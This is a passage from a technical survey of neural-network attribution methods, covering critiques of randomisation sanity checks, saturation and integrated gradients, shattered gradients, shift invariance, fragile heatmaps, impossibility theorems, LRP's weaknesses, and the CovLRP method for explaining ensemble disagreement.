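The most detailed criticism of the randomisation test comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Most of them had helped to develop LRP. They compared the test with an occlusion test, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers. The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and tracked the predicted probability. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients at finding influential patches, but they did worse than those three methods in the randomisation test.

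Binder and colleagues give two explanations for the disagreement. The first is that the test rewards noise. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two heatmaps, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two heatmaps of independent random noise have an expected covariance of zero, which makes this factor tiny. A method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good performance in the test may come from their noisiness.

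The second explanation is that random weights don't change everything about the network. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a good heatmap should give the lake a low score before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a group of small activations outweighs a group of large ones under random weights. The probability is about 3% if the groups are the same size and the large activations are ten times as big.

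Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP heatmap barely changed. A large change in the heatmap would have been misleading, because the network's output was largely the same.

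They also cite earlier objections. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly showed in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if the signs of the attribution scores are kept. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld found in 2021 that some methods fail because of the task the network learned, even though they do depend on its weights.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by the size of the change, but they are a weaker defence of the z⁺ rule. The comparison between two classes uses a single trained network, so neither random weights nor skipped layers can explain an unchanged heatmap. The shared lower layers make some similarity likely, but the matrix argument implies that the heatmaps become practically identical, as they did in the experiments. The noise objection applies to the SSIM values of 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods, which may look better than they should.

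### Revised tests

Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should change when the model's behaviour changes, but recommend the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check. They suggest two refinements: comparing only the input features to which the unrandomised layers respond, and leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that both are hard to define in general and may need adapting to each architecture.

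Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two other revisions in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024). Smooth MPRT averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage a method gets from being noisy. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes. It assumes that a trained network should give a more orderly explanation than a random one. Because it doesn't compare heatmaps directly, it avoids the bias in SSIM, but a high score shows only that the heatmap became less orderly, not that the original scores were correct.

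Researchers still use the original test for new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), which computes relevance scores for wavelets (localised patterns at different scales) instead of pixels, applies cascading randomisation to a ResNet-18 and reports that the correlation with the original explanation falls significantly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the white box check, which doesn't use random weights. Researchers apply an explanation method to a model whose reasoning they already know and compare the explanation with that reasoning. This tests correctness directly, but only on models simple enough to understand without the explanation.

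## Saturated, noisy and unstable gradients

The plain gradient passes the randomisation test, so it depends on the whole network. But it describes the network only at one exact input. It can be zero for a feature the output depends on, or change sharply between two nearly identical images. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, or average it along a path, solve some of these problems but introduce others.

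### Saturation and integrated gradients

A function is saturated where it has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one feature and one neuron:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the squared gradient and gradient × input are both zero. Yet $x$ is the only feature, and changing it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that if an input and a reference differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

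Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference $\tilde{x}$ to the input and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature moved:

$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x} + \alpha (x - \tilde{x})}\, d\alpha.$$

From 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Software approximates the integral with a sum over many small steps, and comparing the total of the computed scores with $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$ is a simple way to check whether there are enough steps.

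We can saturate the running example by capping its output at 5. At $(3, 2)$ the uncapped output is 7, so the capped output is 5 and its gradient is $(0, 0)$. On the straight path from the origin to $(3, 2)$, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ for the first seventh of the way, $(2, 1)$ until three quarters of the way, and zero after that. Integrated gradients gives $(4.07, 0.93)$, which sums to 5.

The user still has to choose the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with an output near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero embedding. They also justify the straight line. Methods that add up gradients along a path are the only ones that always satisfy four requirements:

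- the scores add up to the difference in output;
- features that the function ignores get zero;
- the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores;
- two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

Among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. Averaging over several paths can also treat them alike, but it can give different attributions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients from the origin attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley values, which change one feature at a time and average over both orders, give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

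*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that saturated stretches of the path, where the output hardly changes, can still contribute substantially to the scores. This can happen when large effects cancel. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise at the same rate and the gradient is $(5, -5)$, the output stays flat while the score of $x_1$ grows and that of $x_2$ falls. A variant of the method that discards these stretches was more faithful to ImageNet classifiers and less sensitive to noise.

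### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. They first took untrained networks with a single input and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and gradients at neighboring inputs were almost uncorrelated.

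They also proved how fast the similarity disappears. A network's gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output that run through active neurons, where each path contributes the product of its weights. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they activate the same paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both. A neuron that is active for the first input then has a 50% chance of being active for the second, so each layer halves the share of common paths. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the gradients is

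$$\frac{1}{2^L},$$

which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

Skip connections slow this decay because both inputs fully share the route around each layer and half share the route through it. Each layer therefore multiplies the correlation by ¾ instead of ½, which still leaves only 0.06 after ten layers. Combining skip connections with batch normalisation slows the decay much more, because it reduces the influence of later layers relative to what the skip connections carry. The correlation then falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales the part of each layer that the skip connection bypasses. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$. Without skip connections, it is indistinguishable from zero.

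The theorems apply to fully connected networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, but they didn't measure by how much. They found the same pattern in untrained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The gradients lost their structure quickly with depth in plain networks but kept some of it in 50-layer networks with skip connections. The assumption about shared neurons describes typical pairs of inputs, but two almost identical photographs activate mostly the same neurons, so their gradients should be more alike than the formula suggests.

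Shattering is a plausible cause of the speckle in gradient heatmaps, and averaging over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, is the obvious remedy.

### Constants that do not affect the prediction

Some scores change when someone rewrites a network without changing any of its predictions. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant $m$ to every input and compensate in the bias of each first-layer neuron. If the new bias is $b - w \cdot m$, the neuron's total is

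$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b,$$

exactly as before. The rest of the network and the gradient are also unchanged. Gradient × input does change, because it now multiplies the gradient by $x + m$.

In the running example, subtracting 3 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$ moves the input from $(3, 2)$ to $(0, 0)$. Adjusting the biases to compensate gives the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 + 6)$, which still output 1 and 6. The gradient is still $(2, 1)$, but gradient × input changes from $(6, 2)$ to $(0, 0)$.

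Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. One network received pixels coded from 0 to 1, and the other received the same pixels coded from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, while gradient × input and integrated gradients from an all-zero reference did not. Integrated gradients from a black image gave the same heatmap for both networks, because the pixel value for black shifted with the data. When the constant shift was a checkered pattern instead of a uniform value, the pattern appeared in the heatmaps even with the black reference. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

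The shift changes which image the all-zero reference represents, so the test reveals a hidden assumption more than an error. If the user also adds the checkered pattern to the reference, integrated gradients gives the original scores. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which removes uniform shifts but doesn't guarantee reliable scores under every transformation. It is safer to state the reference explicitly and keep it representing the same real-world input.

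The second kind of irrelevant constant appears at the output. A classifier usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $q(x)$ to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{q(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla q$, where $q$ can be any function.

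Suppose the running example's output of 7 is the logit for "cat", and the logit for "dog" is always 5. The probability of "cat" is then 88%. Adding $q = -2x_1 - x_2$ to both logits changes them to −1 and −3. The probability is still 88%, but the gradient of the "cat" logit changes from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. An alteration that left the probabilities unchanged strongly distorted GradCAM heatmaps computed from the logits, but did not affect those computed from the probabilities.

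One remedy is to explain the probability instead of the logit, but this can bring saturation back. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the difference between the logits times $p(1 - p)$, which is about 0.1 when $p = 0.88$ and 0.0001 when $p = 0.9999$. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems, because $q$ cancels and the difference does not saturate. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the results of gradient-based methods differed considerably depending on whether they explained logits or probabilities, and logits gave better localisation despite their theoretical weakness.

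Logit gradients often resemble the object in the picture, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this happens because a logit also acts as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical an image is of its class. Its gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with an extra objective that brought this implied density closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and informative, and weakening the match had the opposite effect. The extra objective also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

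This suggests that a clear gradient heatmap may reflect what images of a class look like rather than how the network tells classes apart. The same concern applies to pixel flipping when the tester tracks a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, compared the heatmaps of images that look the same to a person. They used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly. Adding random noise of 8 brightness levels per pixel left the labels unchanged, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from the gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. The heatmaps kept their overall shape fairly well under random noise, so the changes were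 mostly local. Deliberately chosen pixel changes of the same size altered the heatmaps far more and could move the highest scores to a different part of the picture. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a barely visible change to an image can make its heatmap resemble one chosen in advance. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap resembled that of a cat in another photograph. They tested six heatmap methods on VGG-16, with 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. Three other image classifiers gave comparable results.

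Both papers attribute the instability to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, so its direction changes over a short distance where that surface bends sharply. The running example has such a bend where the line $x_1 = x_2$ crosses the contour $f = 7$. The points $(2.7, 2.6)$ and $(2.6, 2.7)$ lie on either side of the bend, 0.14 apart, and both have an output of 7.

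| Method | Scores at $(2.7, 2.6)$ | Scores at $(2.6, 2.7)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | $(4, 1)$ | $(1, 4)$ |
| Gradient × input | $(5.4, 2.6)$ | $(2.6, 5.4)$ |
| Integrated gradients from the origin | $(5.06, 1.94)$ | $(2.28, 4.72)$ |
| z⁺ rule | $(2.46, 4.54)$ | $(2.28, 4.72)$ |

Integrated gradients jumps here because the whole path from the origin lies on one side of the line or the other. This case is unusual, since most paths cross several regions and the method averages the gradients over them.

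For a smooth network, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the relative change can grow with the number of pixels, because many tiny contributions add up. This fits their finding that heatmaps were more stable for the small images of CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

In a ReLU network, all the curvature is concentrated in the kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU, for the explanation only, by softplus, its rounded version:

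$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

A softplus with a large $\beta$ closely approximates the ReLU, and one with a small $\beta$ gives a gentle curve. Between two points with the same output, the direction of the gradient provably changes by at most $\beta C d$, where $C$ depends on the weights and $d$ is the distance between the points along the surface of constant output. Lowering $\beta$ therefore lowers this limit. Because $d$ can be much longer than the straight line between the points, two images that look the same can still have very different gradients.

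With $\beta = 1$, the running example's gradient is $(1.52, 1.47)$ at the first point and $(1.47, 1.52)$ at the second, so the jump has almost disappeared. In the experiments, smoothing restored the original heatmaps for all six methods and made the methods substantially harder to manipulate. For a single ReLU neuron, this smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise. In deeper networks the two are not equivalent but give similar-looking heatmaps, and softplus needs one backward pass where SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. However, the scores describe a smoothed copy of the network, not the original.

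Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, so the network itself is fragile. This is convincing for squared gradients, since the slopes in the running example differ between the two points. It is less convincing for scores meant to explain the size of the output. At both points, $h_1$ contributes at most 0.1 of the total of 7 and $h_2$ contributes the rest, so the reasons for the output hardly change, yet gradient × input reverses the order of the two features.

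### Pixels that the network is not using

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested whether pixels with larger gradients are more useful for classification. Its test, DiffROAR, is a variant of ROAR that trains one network on only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in every image and another on only the bottom $k$ per cent. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful.

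Shah and colleagues averaged five runs on each of four image datasets. The results depended heavily on the network and the data:

- For a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive at every level.
- For the same type of network on pictures of clothing, it was mostly no better than for a random ranking.
- For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%.

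Networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs did much better. Their results were positive at every level, and on the house numbers they beat the standard network by about 10 to 30 percentage points at $k = 10\%$.

Like ROAR, DiffROAR retrains the network, so its results are weak evidence about the original network. Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same uninformative pattern of lines in every image. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients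 highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient for one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images. They proved that this can happen in a simplified setting, where the signal is in one of several possible positions and the rest of the image contains only slight noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal could have been, and zero elsewhere. In a matching experiment with ten inputs, five of which could carry the signal, a trained network gave all five equal weight.

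Giving the uninformative block a score is reasonable as a measure of what would change the output, because drawing a digit there could well change the prediction, but it is wrong as an account of what the network used. In the ten-input experiment, gradient × input would solve this problem because the four unused positions contain zeros. In BlockMNIST, the uninformative block contains lines, so multiplying by the input wouldn't necessarily remove its score. Training a more robust network helps, but it changes the model the user wanted to explain, and Shah and colleagues leave open why it works.

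### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients solves saturation by requiring the scores to add up to a difference in output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this requirement has a cost. The three functions below, each with a single feature, all equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$:

| Function | Slope at $x = 2$ | Integrated gradients from 0 |
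|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | ½ | 1 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $2x$ up to $x = 1$, then $3 - x$ | −1 | 1 |

The score is 1 in every case, so a user cannot tell from it whether raising $x$ from 2 would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem extends this to any number of features. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus its average over the reference inputs. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

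- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the reference inputs lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now take any two ways in which the output might respond to the feature near the input, such as rising and falling. Suppose a user tries to tell them apart from the scores alone. The test's sensitivity is the rate at which it detects the second behaviour, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly recognises the first, each in the worst case over all possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

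$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves equality, with 50% for both, so no test based on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. But the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish models that respond to a sufficiently small change from models that don't.

The theorem shows that integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness and linearity, cannot reliably answer questions about local changes. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and training might produce only models for which the scores are informative.

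Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both questions. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input) could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. They advise defining the question precisely and answering it directly, by changing the feature and running the model many times.

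*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features instead of individual ones can avoid it.

### Which of these failures LRP shares

In ReLU networks, LRP's basic rule equals gradient × input, so it has the same noise, instability and dependence on where zero lies. Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding saturation, but whether it does depends on the network. In their own example, the hidden neuron is off at $x = 2$ and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias, so the basic rule and the z⁺ rule both give $x$ a score of 0. DeepLIFT, with 0 as its reference, gives 1. LRP does help with tanh neurons, which can still pass relevance on when their output is flat.

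LRP also failed the input-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues, but a different rule in the first layer can prevent this. The $w^2$ rule uses only the first-layer weights, which the shift does not change. The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule uses each pixel's distance from its minimum or maximum, which shift with the data. Neither rule helps with logit shifts, because LRP starts from the logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* argues that this problem extends to LRP and DeepLIFT. Starting from the difference between two logits may again fix this.

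The kink in the running example barely affected the z⁺ rule, but the rule isn't stable in general. Dombrowski and colleagues tested six methods, one of which was the z⁺ rule with the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the input, and they could change its heatmaps as drastically as those of the other five. The z⁺ rule distributes relevance according to the activations, which can change in the hidden layers even when the output stays the same.

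LRP can also fail where gradients cannot. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that compute the same function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At $(3, 1)$ both networks output 1. The basic rule without the bias in the denominator gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the first network and $(2, -1)$ for the second, so the scores depend on how the function is written. Integrated gradients from the origin gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. Including the bias in the denominator also removes the discrepancy, because the rule then equals gradient × input and gives $(3, -1)$ for both. However, those scores add up to 2 instead of the output, 1.

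The impossibility theorem doesn't apply directly to the basic rule, because the rule's scores need not add up to the output when a network has biases. Dividing one of these scores by the feature's value gives the slope, provided the value isn't zero, so the basic rule keeps the local information that integrated gradients can lose. The z⁺ rule discards this information, since its scores are never negative and so can't show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

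## Attributing the disagreement of an ensemble: CovLRP

The methods so far explain the output of a single network. Finding which features make several networks disagree about an input requires explaining the ensemble variance $s^2$ instead. Bley and colleagues (*Pattern Recognition*, 2025) explain each network separately and then measure how the explanations vary together. They call the method CovLRP when the explanations come from LRP, and CovGI when they come from gradient × input.

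As an example, the table splits the price of the house from the first section under three models, which deduct 500, 1,000 and 1,500 per year of age.

| Model | Floor area | Age | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | −20,000 | 180,000 |
| B | 200,000 | −40,000 | 160,000 |
| C | 200,000 | −60,000 | 140,000 |

Only the age column varies, and its variance equals the variance of the prices (about 267 million). When several columns vary, their variances usually don't add up to the variance of the prices, because disagreements about different features can reinforce or cancel each other. Covariances measure this effect.

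### Sensitivity analysis as the predecessor

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used the slope of the uncertainty itself. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, so sampling the weights $w$ produces many different networks. Their version also has a random extra input $z$, which stands for influences that nobody measured. The variance of the prediction then splits into two parts:

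$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathrm{E}_z[y \mid w]\big) + \mathrm{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_z(y \mid w)\big].$$

The part on the left is the disagreement between networks after averaging over $z$, which Depeweg and colleagues treat as epistemic uncertainty. The part on the right is the average spread within a network, which they treat as aleatoric. They take the square root of each part, call it $\sigma(x)$, and average its absolute slope over $N$ test inputs:

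$$I_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial \sigma(x_n)}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

In a test with artificial data, $x_1$ determined the shape of a curve and $x_2$ determined the amount of noise around it. The method correctly linked the epistemic part to $x_1$ and the aleatoric part to $x_2$. Depeweg and colleagues also tested it on eight real datasets, one of them about a ship's gas turbine. In that dataset, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor were constant across all records. These two features barely affected the predictions, but they did affect the epistemic uncertainty, because the data contained no other values for them.

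That is a useful warning about what would make the model uncertain, but it doesn't explain why the networks disagree about a turbine at its usual air temperature and pressure.

An ensemble of two linear models makes the difference concrete:

$$y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + 2x_2.$$

These two models have the slopes of the running example on either side of the line $x_1 = x_2$, without the biases. At $(3, 2)$ they predict 8 and 7, so $s^2 = 0.25$. In general $s^2 = (x_1 - x_2)^2/4$, whose gradient at $(3, 2)$ is $(0.5, -0.5)$, so squaring the gradient gives each feature a score of 0.25. The two scores are equal at every input, even at $(3, 0)$, where $x_2$ contributes nothing to either prediction and the models' disagreement can come only from $x_1$.

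The noise argument from the section on squared gradients implies that these scores measure how much small errors in each feature would make $s^2$ fluctuate. They don't divide $s^2$ itself among the features. Another limitation, which Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge, is that sensitivity analysis considers each variable in isolation.

### From products to a covariance matrix

The derivation of CovLRP begins by writing the variance as a sum of products of predictions. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so

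$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} y_m^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M^2} \sum_{m, m'} y_m\, y_{m'}.$$

For the two-member ensemble, this is $\tfrac14 y_1^2 + \tfrac14 y_2^2 - \tfrac12 y_1 y_2$, which equals $16 + 12.25 - 28 = 0.25$ at $(3, 2)$.

Each product then needs an explanation of its own. The members' relevance scores are $(6, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, so

$$y_1 y_2 = (6 + 2)(3 + 4) = 18 + 24 + 6 + 8.$$

The 18 comes from $x_1$ alone and the 8 from $x_2$ alone, while the 24 and the 6 involve both features. The product of two predictions therefore splits into one term for each ordered pair of features. If $R_i^{(m)}$ is the score of feature $i$ for member $m$, the term for the pair $(i, j)$ in $y_m y_{m'}$ is $R_i^{(m)} R_j^{(m')}$.

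This idea comes from BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner et al., 2020) introduced to explain why a network treats two inputs as similar. The similarity score is the dot product of the network's hidden activations for the two inputs. BiLRP runs LRP on each of these activations and multiplies the resulting scores in pairs. CovLRP adapts this method to explain several networks on one input rather than one network on two.

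Adding up the products with the coefficients from the formula for $s^2$ gives the score of each pair:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_m R_i^{(m)} R_j^{(m)} - \bar{R}_i \bar{R}_j = \mathrm{Cov}_m(R_i, R_j),$$

where $\bar{R}_i$ is the average score of feature $i$ over the members. The explanation of the variance is thus the covariance matrix of the members' explanations. In the example, the scores of $x_1$ are 6 and 3, which lie 1.5 above and below their average. The scores of $x_2$ are 2 and 4, which lie 1 below and above theirs. The matrix is

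$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its entries sum to 0.25. The members disagree about both features, but the one that gives more to $x_1$ gives less to $x_2$. The two disagreements mostly cancel, as the negative entries show.

The user runs an ordinary explanation method once for each ensemble member and then computes the covariances, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble. The size of the covariance matrix can also be a problem, since an image with 50,000 pixels has 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. The same formula works for Monte Carlo dropout and any other method that measures uncertainty by the variance of several predictions. If a model predicts several numbers at once, Bley and colleagues add up the covariance matrices for those numbers.

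### Conservation and two special cases

Conservation follows from a standard fact about variances. The covariances of a set of quantities, summed over all pairs, give the variance of their total:

$$\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Cov}_m(R_i, R_j) = \mathrm{Var}_m\Big(\sum_i R_i^{(m)}\Big) = \mathrm{Var}_m(y_m) = s^2.$$

The second equality requires each member's scores to add up to its prediction, which biases can prevent. Suppose $y_1$ gains a bias of 1, so that the predictions at $(3, 2)$ become 9 and 7 and $s^2$ rises to 1. The gradient × input scores don't change, so the matrix still sums to 0.25. The missing 0.75 comes from the members' disagreement about the bias. A bias shared by all members would not create such a gap, because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the variance. Bley and colleagues use a version of the γ rule that keeps the bias in the denominator, so biases can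 absorb relevance in their experiments too, and their matrices need not sum exactly to $s^2$.

CovLRP also gives a score of zero to a feature that no member uses, provided that the underlying scores are zero. It does the same when every member gives the feature the same non-zero score, which is why the floor area of the house gets a score of zero although it accounts for most of the price.

For linear members without biases, $y_m = \sum_i w_i^{(m)} x_i$, the formula simplifies to

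$$R_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}_m(w_i, w_j)\; x_i x_j.$$

A feature therefore contributes to the uncertainty on its own if its value is not zero and the members disagree about its weight. Two features with positive values jointly add to the uncertainty if the members that give one a larger weight tend to do the same for the other. In the example, the weights of $x_1$ are 2 and 1, and those of $x_2$ are 1 and 2, so both variances are 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25. Multiplying the variances by $3^2$ and $2^2$ and the covariance by $3 \cdot 2$ reproduces the matrix.

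ReLU networks have a similar formula when the underlying method is gradient × input. Near the input, each member is linear, so its second derivatives are zero. Differentiating the products $y_m y_{m'}$ twice leaves only products of slopes:

$$\frac{\partial^2 s^2}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j} = 2\, \mathrm{Cov}_m\!\left(\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_i}, \frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_j}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\, \frac{\partial^2 s^2}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, x_i x_j.$$

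The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. For $s^2 = (x_1 - x_2)^2/4$, its entries are 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, which again gives the matrix above.

The Hessian also shows why first derivatives explain uncertainty poorly. The ensemble variance is never negative, so its gradient is zero at any root, and a first-order Taylor decomposition there attributes nothing. If the ensemble members are linear and have no biases, the origin is a root, and the second-order terms there contain all of $s^2$.

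### One score per feature

A matrix of feature pairs is hard to display as a heatmap, so Bley and colleagues suggest two ways of reducing it to one score per feature. The diagonal summary keeps only the entries $R_{ii}$, the variance of each feature's score across the members. The marginal summary adds up each column. This shares every joint contribution equally between its two features and equals the covariance between a feature's score and the prediction:

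$$R_i^{\mathrm{marg}} = \sum_j R_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}_m(R_i, y).$$

The last step again assumes conservation for each member. The table compares both summaries with methods that treat $s^2$ like any other output.

| Scores for $s^2 = 0.25$ at $(3, 2)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary LRP (basic rule) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
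| Covariance, column sums | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Covariance, diagonal | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 |

The column sums add up to $s^2$, and individual sums can be negative. Here $x_2$ gets −0.5 because it offsets part of the disagreement about $x_1$. Setting $x_2$ to zero would raise $s^2$ from 0.25 to 2.25.

For CovGI, however, the column sums add little new information. The slope of $s^2$ with respect to feature $i$ is $2\,\mathrm{Cov}_m(\partial y_m/\partial x_i,\, y_m)$, so without biases each column sum is half the gradient × input score of $s^2$. The same halving corrects products in transformers. For linear members, integrated gradients from the origin and Shapley values with a baseline of zero also give $(0.75, -0.5)$. The covariance approach therefore differs from simpler methods mainly in its diagonal.

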